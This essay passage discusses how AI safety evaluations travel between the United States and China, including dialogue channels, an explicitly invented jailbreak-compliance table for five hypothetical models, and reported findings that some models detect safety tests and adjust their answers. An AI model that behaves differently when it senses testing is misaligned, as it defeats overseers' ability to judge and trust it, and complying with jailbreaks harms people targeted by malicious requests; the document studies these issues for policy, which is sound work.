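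Concordia found in its report for early 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. The finding is about AI in general, which is the kind of evidence Amodei told advocates of a pause to produce.

A foreign critic could translate such work and leave the testing to Chinese organizations, but that would mean accepting their priorities. CAICT ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considers the danger remote, and its November report doesn't discuss biological or nuclear risks. CAICT also observes that Chinese evaluations concentrate on whether models comply with domestic law and values, while foreign ones pay more attention to the most severe risks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory does cover severe risks, most recently in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). But Singer and colleagues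 found the quality of evaluations by CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence "sometimes unclear."

Relying on Chinese evaluators probably does more to make criticism acceptable in Beijing than to keep China hawks in Washington from using it. If anything, hawks will prefer a Chinese source, because criticism of Chinese developers is more convincing when it comes from China.

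### Technical channels between the two countries

Researchers could also give their findings to people in the other country who can use them. Several proposals would create a regular way to do this.

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for subjects on which the two sides already agree. It codes 44 government and company documents line by line, in the original languages, and grades the overlap on each risk. Transparency towards users showed strong overlap, and every other major category except privacy showed at least moderate overlap. The documents were collected in April 2024, and Trump has since revoked one of the main American ones, an executive order by Biden, so the American half of the comparison is out of date.

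Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, found that experts in both countries had warned about AI escaping human control. Wasil and Durgin searched specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their findings don't show how common such experts are. In 2023, some of these experts were among scientists from several countries who jointly recommended "clear red lines" and the immediate shutdown of any AI system that crossed them.

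In March 2026, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called for exploring mutual international recognition of evaluation results, Concordia AI reports. He was speaking at the first meeting of a standards group he chairs. Under such a scheme, the United States and China could accept the results of tests run in each other's laboratories. Each side would need to trust the other's laboratories, which probably means starting with tests that both can repeat on open-weight models.

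A more ambitious plan came out of China's World Internet Conference in November 2025, in a report led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who calls the race narrative a fiction. The report proposed shared testing platforms, cross-border early warnings and emergency procedures that could include halting a model's deployment, all centred on the United Nations. China's internet regulator organizes the conference, but the proposal seems to have come from experts rather than political leaders, since Concordia noted that the official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI.

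Some of the people who would use such a channel already meet. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists a steering committee that includes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, whose organizations both grade American and Chinese developers. Zhou, Andrew Yao and the computer scientist Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley also sit on it, all in a personal capacity. By May 2026, Concordia was reporting that the two governments had launched an AI dialogue and that Chinese experts were cautiously optimistic about it.

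A private channel has the same drawback as UK AISI's early practice, because the public may never learn what was shared. Testers would also have to decide how much to share, since a working jailbreak could be used to cause harm. Test methods and the general type of weakness would be safer to share than the exact prompts.

### One invented result, written three ways

Suppose a researcher uses a jailbreak that anyone can find online to send the same 100 malicious requests to five hypothetical models, each from a different company.

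| Model | Developer's country | Requests the model complied with |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | United States | 6 |
| Birch | United States | 48 |
| Cedar | China | 21 |
| Dogwood | China | 57 |
| Elm | China | 63 |

The researcher could report the result as a country ranking:

> Chinese models complied with 47% of malicious requests, compared with 27% for American models.

An official can quickly turn this into "Chinese AI is nearly twice as dangerous as ours", and then into a reason to buy American or to reject a pause. The averages are correct, but they hide that Birch did much worse than Cedar. The ranking also depends on which models the researcher happened to include. Without Alder, the American figure would be 48%, and the Chinese models would do slightly better.

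A company-by-company version would omit the table's country column. A hostile reader who knows the companies can still say that the two worst models are Chinese and the best is American, and a reader in Beijing can say that an American model did worse than a Chinese one. All three claims are true, and anyone who doubts the speaker can find the missing context in the same table. Elm's customers also learn that they have a problem.

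The last version reports a shared weakness and says what follows from it:

A publicly known jailbreak worked on all five models, and four of them complied with more than a fifth of the malicious requests. This supports holding every developer to the same minimum standard.

This version gives a China hawk almost nothing to quote, but it leaves out Alder's score. That score is the best answer to a lobbyist, who could claim that nobody knows how to make these models safe, so a legal standard would be pointless. Elm's developer can also say that everyone has the same problem, although Elm complied with ten times as many requests as Alder.

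The researcher would do better to open with the shared weakness and put the company table below it. Anyone can still work out the national averages in a minute, but an official who does so has to defend the calculation, and a journalist who checks it will come across Birch.

FAR.AI published its jailbreaking tests in much this form. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* names the companies and reports that every weakness belongs to a known class of attack for which defences already exist. Alongside the results, FAR.AI published a minimum standard built from defences that other developers already use, and suggested that governments use it in public purchasing, in deciding where to spend testing budgets, and in international coordination. All four models tested were American, so the example doesn't show how officials would treat a similar report that included DeepSeek.

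### Whether careful wording survives quotation

Officials have already recast technical reports that came with disclaimers, as Lutnick did with CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, and journalists can do the same. Neo Research, a testing laboratory in Singapore, measured how often models recognized that they were in a safety test and adjusted their answers. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* gives the figures as 60% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, 39% for Zhipu's GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest score, nearly 80%, but the article doesn't mention this until its fourth paragraph, under a headline about Chinese models. The emphasis may partly come from Neo Research, which specializes in testing Chinese models.

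In another case, news coverage kept the original framing. UK AISI had compared the cyber capabilities of open-weight and closed models, and Semafor reported that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The leading open models are mostly Chinese, so Semafor could have written about China catching up instead.

Two news stories don't establish a rule, but they suggest why one framing lasted longer than the other. A disclaimer is a separate sentence, so anyone quoting the number can leave it out. UK AISI's number is itself a comparison, so anyone who wants a figure about China has to redo the analysis. Choosing which groups to compare therefore probably protects a finding better than careful phrasing does.

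None of these measures will stop an official who wants a national comparison, because CAISI already publishes them. But testing American models in the same way, leaving out national averages and stating which policy the result supports do the public almost no harm, so they are worth doing even if they only occasionally help. Withholding a company's name deprives users of a warning, so it is justified only if it considerably reduces hostility, and CAICT's results give no reason to expect that.

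Publishing scores for both Elm and Birch also helps when someone quotes only one of them. If a senator reads out only Elm's score at a hearing, a witness can reply with Birch's.
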